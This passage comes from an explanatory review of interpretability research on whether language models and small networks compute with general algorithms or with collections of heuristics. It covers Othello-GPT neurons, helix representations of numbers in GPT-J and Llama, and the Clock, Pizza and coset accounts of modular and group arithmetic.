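In layer 7, ablating the neurons instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The team attributes this to the network having learned to give every legal move the same probability. Three sets of neurons could each raise the probability of a move that is legal along three lines, but that move should be no more probable than one that is legal along a single line, so the last layer may be removing the excess.

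Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, whatever those moves were. This can help with prediction because corners are out of reach at the start of a game, and edges and corners are more often legal later. The team did not determine how the network uses this information.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts late in the game. From about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. By then, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simple cue such as "surrounded by discs" may be enough to identify them. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses the board and the shortcuts together.

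The 2024 team did not rule out a single short algorithm existing alongside the rules. They thought a bag of heuristics might explain why the network makes mistakes, since a simple program for Othello would make none, but they had not examined the mistakes. The error rate of 0.01% applies only to the network's top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had the network generate 1,000 games by picking moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, and 885 contained only legal moves. That works out to an illegal move about 0.2% of the time.

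The team was also concerned about the network's size. With 2,048 neurons in each of its 8 layers, the network has about 16 neurons for every pattern, which leaves plenty of room for separate rules. A smaller network might have to learn something more general.

### Turning neurons into written rules

The 2024 team searched for neurons that matched patterns it already had in mind. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues, including two members of the 2024 team, used a program to find the rules instead. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions could be about the state of any square, the last move, or the discs that move flipped.

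A tree can be rewritten as a list of conditions. Suppose a neuron's tree first asks whether C1 is empty. If so, it asks whether D2 is "theirs", and if that is true as well, whether E3 is "mine". Three yeses lead to a high predicted activation. If D2 is not "theirs", the tree asks about C2 and C3 instead, and two yeses there also lead to a high activation. The neuron's rule is then

(C1 empty AND D2 theirs AND E3 mine) OR (C1 empty AND D2 not theirs AND C2 theirs AND C3 mine).

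AND joins the conditions along each path to a high activation, and OR joins the paths. In this invented example, the neuron detects that C1 is a legal move, either along a diagonal or along row C. With such a rule for every neuron, a researcher can look up which neurons should respond to a given pattern.

Singh and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that its tree predicts. R² exceeded 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, or 45%. Trees also did better than a linear model that adds up a few features of the board, which suggests that many neurons respond to combinations of conditions.

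To test the trees, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but performance fell sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, especially in layers 5 and 6. So the trees captured what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves. However, the trees take the true board as input rather than the network's internal representation of it, so the experiment does not test how the network computes the board state.

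A second experiment tested individual rules. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other, the control, was present. They found weaker results for the 12 squares next to the centre, where neurons may share more of their work. These are the results for the other 48:

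| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34% of cases | 8% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns in their rules than for other patterns. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even after Singh and colleagues removed every neuron they had matched to the pattern. They infer that the network has other ways of predicting the move. Overall accuracy also hardly changed, but this measure is insensitive because a weakened legal move usually still ranks above the illegal ones.

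The remaining 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may not follow rules at all, or they may follow rules that the trees can't express. For example, a line that captures three discs involves five squares (one empty, three "theirs" and one "mine"), and a tree with four questions can't check them all. A neuron might also respond to a smoothly varying quantity, or contribute to a computation visible only across a group of neurons. At least 45% of the layer's neurons therefore follow rules, but this is no reason to assume that the rest do too.

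The well-described neurons are also concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns the board into legal moves. For this step, the correct answer is itself a list of patterns. There is less evidence for separate rules in the earlier layers, which work out the colours of the discs.

### Circuits that serve the whole board

Jim Maar found a different kind of mechanism in those layers. His *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) describes global circuits that carry tile colours and flips from earlier moves to the current one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the flip circuits are not rule-based and could not have been found with their trees.

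*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces a similar circuit in one randomly chosen game. At the eighth move, made by white, the network copied the ownership of D2 from white's previous turn, when the disc also belonged to the player moving. It took the ownership of three other discs from black's turn in between and reversed it. It also registered that the latest move had flipped C3. Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads that alternate in this way, some attending only to one player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

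This looks more like a general method than the rule about A4 does. An attention head applies the same transformation to everything it copies, so it can copy the colours of many squares at once, and the reversal works for all of them. The method has a short description: take the board from earlier moves, switch "mine" and "theirs" where the turn has changed, and add the latest flips.

The network seems to represent flips as a separate quantity. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to detect which discs the last move had flipped, with an F1 score of 0.97. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.7 to 0.5.

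But the copying can't replace local rules entirely. Each layer can read only what previous layers wrote at earlier moves, so the boards copied in early layers are unfinished and may contain mistakes. The network must also work out which discs the latest move captured, and the rule about A4 is a guess at that. The heuristics may therefore supply one step of a more general procedure. No one has measured how much of the finished board comes from copying and how much from local rules.

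The finished board is a single representation that all the pattern neurons seem to depend on, whichever components produced it. Singh and colleagues erased the directions used by their board probe, which had been 99.4% accurate, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe did no better than chance, so there was no second copy of the board that a linear probe could find.

That board representation also has internal structure. A linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe from one vector per square, one vector per state and a shared rule for combining them. It reached the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Squares that are close together on the board also tended to have similar vectors,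 although the network had never received information about the layout. This shorter description applies to the board representation that the network produces. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes the board from these parts, and the neurons that produce the representation could still be following separate rules for separate squares.

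## The case for a hidden algorithm: numbers on a helix in GPT-J and Llama

A language model that adds numbers might represent the sum internally, as a shared intermediate result comparable to Othello-GPT's board. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled as heuristics could then be parts of a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark described such a procedure in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a few months after the "bag of heuristics" paper appeared. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as Nikankin and colleagues had, and Llama 3.1-8B, the successor to Llama 3-8B. They argue that each model stores a number as a point on a helix and adds two numbers by adding angles, like adding hours on a clock face.

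### Repeating patterns in number vectors

Earlier work had found that language models represent numbers with repeating patterns. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, further on problems such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it solved 99.7% of unseen ones. They then looked at which numbers each layer gave extra weight to. For most MLP layers these were numbers near the correct answer, 108. For one layer they were all the even numbers, and for others they were numbers with the correct last digit.

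They separated these preferences with Fourier analysis, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of regular waves. The period of a wave is the distance after which it repeats. Long waves conveyed the rough size of the answer, while short ones, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, picked out remainders. When Zhou and colleagues filtered out one kind of wave, accuracy changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
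|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 99% | 6% |
| Short | 98% | 78% | 27% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. The short waves came from the model's original training on general text. A copy trained only on sums, starting from random weights, had none and reached only 94% accuracy, with many answers off by one.

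The three rules also singled out 158 by combining a rough range with a remainder, so this finding could support either view. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists Zhou and colleagues under evidence for heuristics and Kantamneni and Tegmark under evidence for an algorithm in its literature review, although the two teams found waves with nearly the same periods.

The waves are also weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, but also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe recovered a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance. On the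 transformer's vectors, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

### A number as a point on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same short periods in GPT-J, along with a direction in which the vectors for 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line. They combined the two into one formula for the vector at a number's position:

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

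The bracket contains nine quantities calculated from *a*, but only eight vary, because the sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number. *C* is a table of weights, the same for every *a*, that converts the nine quantities into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of GPT-J's residual stream.

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial. On the period-10 dial, the hand moves 36° per unit and returns to the top after ten, so its position gives the last digit. On the period-100 dial, it moves 3.6° per unit. One dial combined with a straight line traces a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four dials and call the result a generalized helix.

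To add 36 and 59, one adds the angles on each dial and drops any full turns.

| Dial | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 5, 15, 25, …, 195 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight-line term excludes 195, which leaves 95.

The period-100 dial and the line would be enough if the network could read them exactly, but its vectors are noisy, so the other dials help. Suppose the period-100 dial reads 95 but could be off by 10° either way. The answer could then be anything from 93 to 97. Neighbouring digits on the period-10 dial are 36° apart, so the network can still read the last digit as 5 with the same error, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

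Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the line alone would be enough for GPT-J to add. They fitted a line to its number vectors, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding positions along it. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. They conjecture that the dials protect the calculation from small errors.

### Does GPT-J use the helix?

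The test problems were all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J because its neurons have a simpler form than Llama's.

They tested the formula by activation patching. To test it on 36 + 59, for example, they would run GPT-J on a different sum, such as 12 + 59, replace the vector at the first number with helix(36), and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. They compared the helix with the model's real vector for the number and with two other nine-part descriptions, one using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most (the principal components) and the other using a polynomial in *a*. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

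| Problem | Real vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, whole-number part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real vector and clearly beat both alternatives. It did even better for subtraction. For division it did no better than the polynomial, and for multiplication it recovered only 66%. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that these tasks may rely on further structure in the number vectors.

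Several checks suggest that the formula doesn't fit just because it is flexible. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers worked on the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. When a period-100 helix was fitted to only the numbers that don't end in 3, the vector for 93 landed between those for 89 and 95. Removing the helix directions from a number's vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

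### The proposed stages

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has layers numbered 0 to 27, solves 36 + 59 in four stages:

1. It represents 36 and 59 as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14–18 combine them into the helix for 95.
4. MLP layers 19–27 convert that helix into logits, with help from a few attention heads.

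They call this the Clock algorithm, after a procedure that other researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition.

The second stage needs few components. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices of the two numbers, five write the helix of the answer to the output, and four do some of both. Only those four could help to form the sum, so the MLP layers must do most of that work. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95% of the effect of patching them all.

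The evidence for the third and fourth stages comes from where each layer's output goes. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLP outputs increasingly resemble the helix for the sum, and they affect the answer mainly through later components. From layer 19 on, the resemblance weakens and more of the effect goes straight to the logits. At some layers, the nine-part helix for the sum describes the last position better than its 27 principal components.

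The neurons follow the same division. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the 4,587 most influential neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the others to their average values. GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. They then described the input to each of these neurons with a formula that gives *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* each a linear term and four waves, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the network kept about 75% of the performance these neurons had contributed. Up to layer 18, the neurons relied mainly on the waves for *a* and *b*, and after that on the waves for *a* + *b*.

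This result matters for the heuristics because a neuron that follows the period-10 wave of the sum could be mistaken for a rule about last digits. A formula with only 27 fitted numbers describes how such a neuron responds to 10,000 problems. But a quarter of the performance is lost, and each neuron needs its own 27 numbers. The formula also uses *a* + *b* as an input, so its success doesn't show how the network computes the sum.

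The account does offer an explanation for GPT-J's mistakes. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a failure to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits summed to more than 10. They then found that the model's final logits rise and fall with a period of 10. For 36 + 59, 85 and 105 therefore also get high logits, because they have the same position as 95 on the period-10 dial.

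### The step that forms the sum

Adding angles is easy on paper, but the network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To get the cosine and sine of *x* + *y*, it would need the identities

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

On the period-10 dial, 36 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 has (0.81, −0.59). The identities give (−1, 0), which lies at 180° and stands for 5. Adding the coordinates, as the residual stream does, gives (0, −1.18), which lies at 270°, halfway between the two original angles, where a digit of 7.5 would be. The network therefore has to multiply the coordinates or do something equivalent.

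Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the identities, but they could not isolate this computation. This matters because the third stage does the actual adding. MLP layers 14–18 might build the helix for 95 with a general method for combining angles, or with many rules about particular pairs of numbers. In the second case, an ensemble of heuristics would do the addition and the helix would only store the result.

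The evidence was also weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The helix fit Llama's vectors for the individual numbers well, but the helix for the sum had less effect at the last position than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark also noticed that the Llama neurons in the heuristics study activated in different patterns from those they had found in GPT-J. They think Llama probably uses a modified procedure, and say the Clock algorithm may be "one method of an ensemble" in any of these models.

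Fu and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on addition, give another reason to expect variety. When the answer was split into several three-digit tokens, the networks learned circular representations of numbers. Each token is then a sum with multiples of 1,000 removed, so its value returns to 0 after 999. When the answer was a single token, as in the studies of GPT-J and Llama, several strategies worked, and the representation a network learned depended on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts its weights during training.

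### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found much of the missing step in Llama 3.1-8B. To answer a question such as "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. Llama represents the months in a circle, which might have suggested that it would find the answer by moving around a dial with 12 positions.

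Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activity between prompts at layer 18. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February". Activity from the question about August made it answer an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Transplants from months to sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never gave a month. The model often names the wrong month when it has to count past December, as in "twenty months after October". Even then, the transplant often showed that the model had the right sum, which is 30 in this example.

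In layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, do most of the adding. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 fell from 95% to 24%, but setting the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron writes an arrow, scaled by its activation, on its group's dial. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in the period-10 group add up to an arrow pointing at 2, the last digit of 22.

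Llama's neurons are well suited to this because each multiplies two readings of the incoming vector. In questions about hours, one neuron in the period-5 group multiplies a reading that responds to starting hours divisible by five by another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons similarly use one reading for each number. The identities require such products, but for ordinary sums, both readings in all 28 neurons mix the two numbers. Feucht and colleagues have therefore located the step and shown what it produces, but the exact multiplication remains a hypothesis.

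On its own, that period-5 neuron would count as a heuristic. But the neurons in its group together produce a position that represents the sum, rather than directly promoting particular months or hours. Later layers convert this shared intermediate result into a month, a weekday, an hour or a number. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, the company's plain-language account of its study, attributes this reuse to the limited number of parameters a network has for learning new abilities.

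### Separate circuits for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) proposed a different hidden procedure, closer to column addition, in which separate groups of MLP neurons work out the units, tens and hundreds digits at the same time. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. A neuron in the units group, for example, would respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both have 7 + 1 in the units column.

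To test a group, they replaced its activity in one sum with its activity in another. For example, when Llama 3-8B is solving 347 + 231 = 578, giving the units neurons their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, the model switched to the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3-70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

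When the answer did change, the other digits usually stayed the same, which supports separate groups. However, swapping the units neurons in Llama 3-8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points, and about 30 of those points went to numbers that don't combine digits from the two sums. Together, the groups also included about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer on average, compared with the 1% that Kantamneni and Tegmark needed in GPT-J.

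The main experiments left out sums that involve carrying. In a further test, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activity of the units neurons during 347 + 231 = 578 with their activity during 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The model favoured 572 over 582, so the swap changed the units digit without adding one to the tens. They conclude that other components probably handle carrying. Carrying connects the columns, so until someone finds those components, the digit groups are only part of an algorithm for addition.

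Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are fragments of these groups. They examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each of ten layers. A neuron for even answers belonged to the units group, and one for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The check was small and informal, but it organizes the labels by digit, which the heuristics study did not report.

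The digit groups are partly compatible with the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits form a generalized helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The period-10 dial gives the units digit, and a neuron for answers with 9 in the tens place would respond to one tenth of the period-100 dial. The two accounts differ over whether the model forms the sum by combining whole numbers on each dial or by adding the digits in each column. No one has tested them against each other on the same neurons.

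### One code for addition and subtraction

If a model used an unrelated set of rules for each operation, we would not expect 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, which both equal 52, to produce the same internal state. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared such problems in Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model. For each operation, it identified 22 directions in the model's activity that control the answer. Replacing the activity along these directions with activity from a problem whose answer is 71 usually makes the model write 71.

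The directions found for one operation also worked for the other, with 77% of the effect on average. Between typed and pictured versions of the same operation, they kept only 53% of the effect, but a single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91%. The model seems to arrange numbers the same way in all four cases, but along somewhat different directions for text and images.

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so Juan and colleagues could test whether it computes the whole answer in advance. They isolated 13 of the 22 directions that do not directly influence the choice of the current digit. Just before the model wrote the first digit, they changed these from a state for 52 to a state for 57. The model still wrote 5, and in 78% of such tests its most likely next digit matched the new number. The full answer therefore exists as one internal quantity before the model writes any of it.

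These results support a shared representation of the answer, but not necessarily a helix. In Llama 3.1-8B, the 11 controlling directions most closely aligned with the dials had 84% of the full effect, compared with 23% for the corresponding 11 in Gemma. Setting the dials directly made the intended number the most likely answer in 52% of attempts in Llama, but in only about 5% in Gemma, which is near chance. Juan and colleagues also made their main interventions at layer 43 of 48, after most of the calculation. A lookup table or an ensemble of heuristics could deliver its result in the same shared form.

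### How far the procedure reaches

Adding angles is a short, general procedure, so it fits the definition of an algorithm better than a collection of separate rules. Its range is small, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums up to 198, and in GPT-J, positions along the main direction that separates numbers jump at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A dial with a period of 100 puts 95 and 1,095 at the same position, whereas column addition needs no new parts for longer numbers.

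*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training improved a network's internal representation of addition problems, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in the training examples. A linear probe measured the representation by testing whether the vector at the answer position contained the remainders of the two numbers and of their sum. The collapse doesn't prove that the network lacked an addition procedure, because it may have been unable to represent the longer numbers.

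## The case for a hidden algorithm: modular addition and the mechanisms later unified

Nobody has yet traced every step by which a language model computes a sum, because the model does so much besides arithmetic. Small networks that only do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, are easier to analyze. From 2023 on, researchers gave several seemingly incompatible accounts of how these networks work, and in 2025 one team argued that all of them describe versions of a single algorithm. That algorithm adds up the contributions of coarse, overlapping detectors, so it looks a lot like a bag of heuristics.

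### Addition on a dial

Addition modulo *n* keeps only the remainder after the sum is divided by *n*. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves 1. Modulo 113, 90 + 60 is 37, because 150 divided by 113 leaves 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 give 113 × 113 = 12,769 addition problems, few enough for a network to store them all. Researchers therefore train the network on some of the problems and test it on the rest.

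Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of these problems, and it eventually solved nearly all the others. The network represented each number by its position on several dials, like the helix without its straight line. On a dial of frequency *k*, the hand moves *k*/113 of a full turn each time the number increases by 1. The frequencies that mattered were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

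To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their angles on each dial by the trigonometric identities that Kantamneni and Tegmark later suspected in GPT-J. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113,

and sums the scores over the dials. This is the procedure that became known as the Clock. The correct answer scores 1 on every dial. Wrong answers can come close on some dials but do badly on others. Here are the scores for 90 + 60, if all dials count equally.

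| Frequency | Score for 37 (correct) | Score for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The first dial gives nearly the same reading for 37 and 45, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. The dials with frequencies 35 and 52 give clearly different readings for the two numbers.

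The evidence for this procedure is much stronger than anything available for GPT-J. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula containing waves of a single frequency, and accuracy did not change when Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's values.

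### A second way to add angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network led to a different method. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight. Such a layer can only average the two numbers' vectors. For 36 and 59 on the period-10 dial, the average points to 270° instead of the correct 180°.

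But doubling 270° gives 540°, which is 180° after a full turn. The network with fixed attention takes this route: it averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the result. Doubling needs no multiplication of one input by the other. It needs only absolute values, since

cos 2*t* ≈ |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|,

and a pair of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, can produce an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues called the method the Pizza, because the averages for all pairs with the same sum fall inside the circle, in two opposite slices.

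The two methods give different logits on each dial:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the dial. On a 12-hour clock, it is 0.97 for 2 and 3, which are neighbours, and 0.26 for 12 and 5, which have the same sum modulo 12. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the average falls on the centre, so the factor is 0 and every candidate gets the same score.

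A single Pizza dial therefore fails on a class of problems, and the network makes up for this by using several. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one dial in the representation of the inputs, accuracy dropped to 32.8%. With three dials it was 91.4%. Each of the three was also paired with another dial that turned twice as fast, so numbers opposite each other on the first were close together on the second. With all six dials, the network solved every problem. Zhong and colleagues describe this as error correction by an ensemble, which would also be a fair description of the rules that single out 158.

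To tell the methods apart in other networks, they measured how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. This "distance irrelevance" runs from 0 to 1 and should be low for a Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. As they increased the attention strength from fixed to ordinary, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, though some may have been hybrids. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clearly circular representations, and about 10% of the deeper ones did.

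### Neurons that compute an area

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every possible input, which doesn't explain how the neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for networks with fixed attention. Apart from scaling factors, each neuron contributes to the logit of candidate *c* the amount

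ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] × cos(*wc* + 2*φ*).

The angle *φ* differs from neuron to neuron. It determines which sums activate the neuron, and the angle in the neuron's output is almost exactly twice as large. The values of *φ* are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and if there were infinitely many of them, the sum over neurons would be an integral with a simple value:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

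taken over one full turn. An integral is the area under a curve, and one can estimate it by filling the area with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. No rectangle contains the answer, and moving all of them a little around the circle would do just as well.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3–5%. They also proved, from the weights alone and without trying every input, that the error stayed below 48–70%, depending on the dial. These bounds are loose, but an explanation with no content would have given a bound of 100% or more. The structure was common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had neurons whose main input and output frequencies always matched. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the dials.

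Yip and colleagues also noticed that the Clock formula fit this supposed Pizza network's logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. This happens because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. That wave contributes most to the right answer where the Pizza formula gives little signal, so the logits hardly depend on *a* − *b*. Two networks can therefore produce almost the same logits through different internal procedures.

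### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements that can be combined in ways that can always be undone. The 120 permutations of five objects form another group, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a generalized Clock, which converts each element into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and reads off the result. Mathematicians call these matrices a representation of the group.

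Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and came to a different conclusion. Almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values and were constant within blocks of permutations. These blocks were cosets, the equal-sized parts into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 of the 120 permutations that put object 1 in position 5 form a coset.

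A typical neuron responds only if the combined permutation does *not* put a certain object in a certain position. With five objects and five positions, there are 25 such conditions. If each condition had an ideal detector, any permutation would activate 20 detectors and leave five silent, and the five silent detectors would identify the permutation. Stander and colleagues found that the output weights use the neurons in almost exactly this way.

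Some neurons are cruder still. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many swaps produce it, and combining an even one with an odd one, in either order, gives an odd one. One neuron responds to only one of these two orders, so the answer is always odd when the neuron is active and even in two cases out of three when it is inactive.

Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a warning about how hard it is to be confident in this kind of research, even on a task that mathematicians understand completely. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) offered another account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and checked it with proofs like those of Yip and colleagues.

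### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the earlier accounts of modular addition all describe one algorithm, and that cosets are central to it. They posted the paper in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year.

The idea starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Take addition modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, and the problem 47 + 54 = 101, so that the answer is *c* = 10. One can find it without ever computing 101. Modulo 7, both numbers leave 5, and 5 + 5 = 10 leaves 3. Modulo 13, they leave 8 and 2, which add up to 10. So

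*c* ≡ 3 (mod 7), which allows 3, **10**, 17, 24, 31, 38, 45, 52, 59, 66, 73, 80 and 87;

*c* ≡ 10 (mod 13), which allows **10**, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.

Only 10 is on both lists. (The preprint's main text gives the second modulus as 3, but its appendix gives 13.) The theorem guarantees exactly one match whenever the smaller moduli have no common factor. If each number gets one point for each condition it meets, 10 gets two points, 18 numbers get one and the other 72 get none. Twenty detectors, one for each possible remainder, could handle all 8,281 problems. The rules for 158 relied on the same fact, since a number's last digit and its remainder after division by 3 together identify it within any range of thirty consecutive numbers.

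This can't be how a network adds modulo 59 or 113, which are prime and have no smaller moduli to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the notion of a coset. Consider a wave that completes 11 turns over 66 numbers. It repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, and these numbers form an exact coset. Over 67 numbers, the same 11 turns give a wave that repeats every 6.09 numbers. Its value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and it keeps falling with each further step. The numbers 55, 61, 0, 6 and 12 are no longer equivalent, but a neuron that follows the wave treats them as nearly the same. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Formally, it contains every number one can reach from a centre *c* in a limited number of steps of size *d*:

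{*c* − *k*₁*d*, …, *c* − *d*, *c*, *c* + *d*, …, *c* + *k*₂*d*}.

The step size *d* depends on the frequency *f*. When *f* and *n* have no common factor, *d* is the number for which *f* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*.

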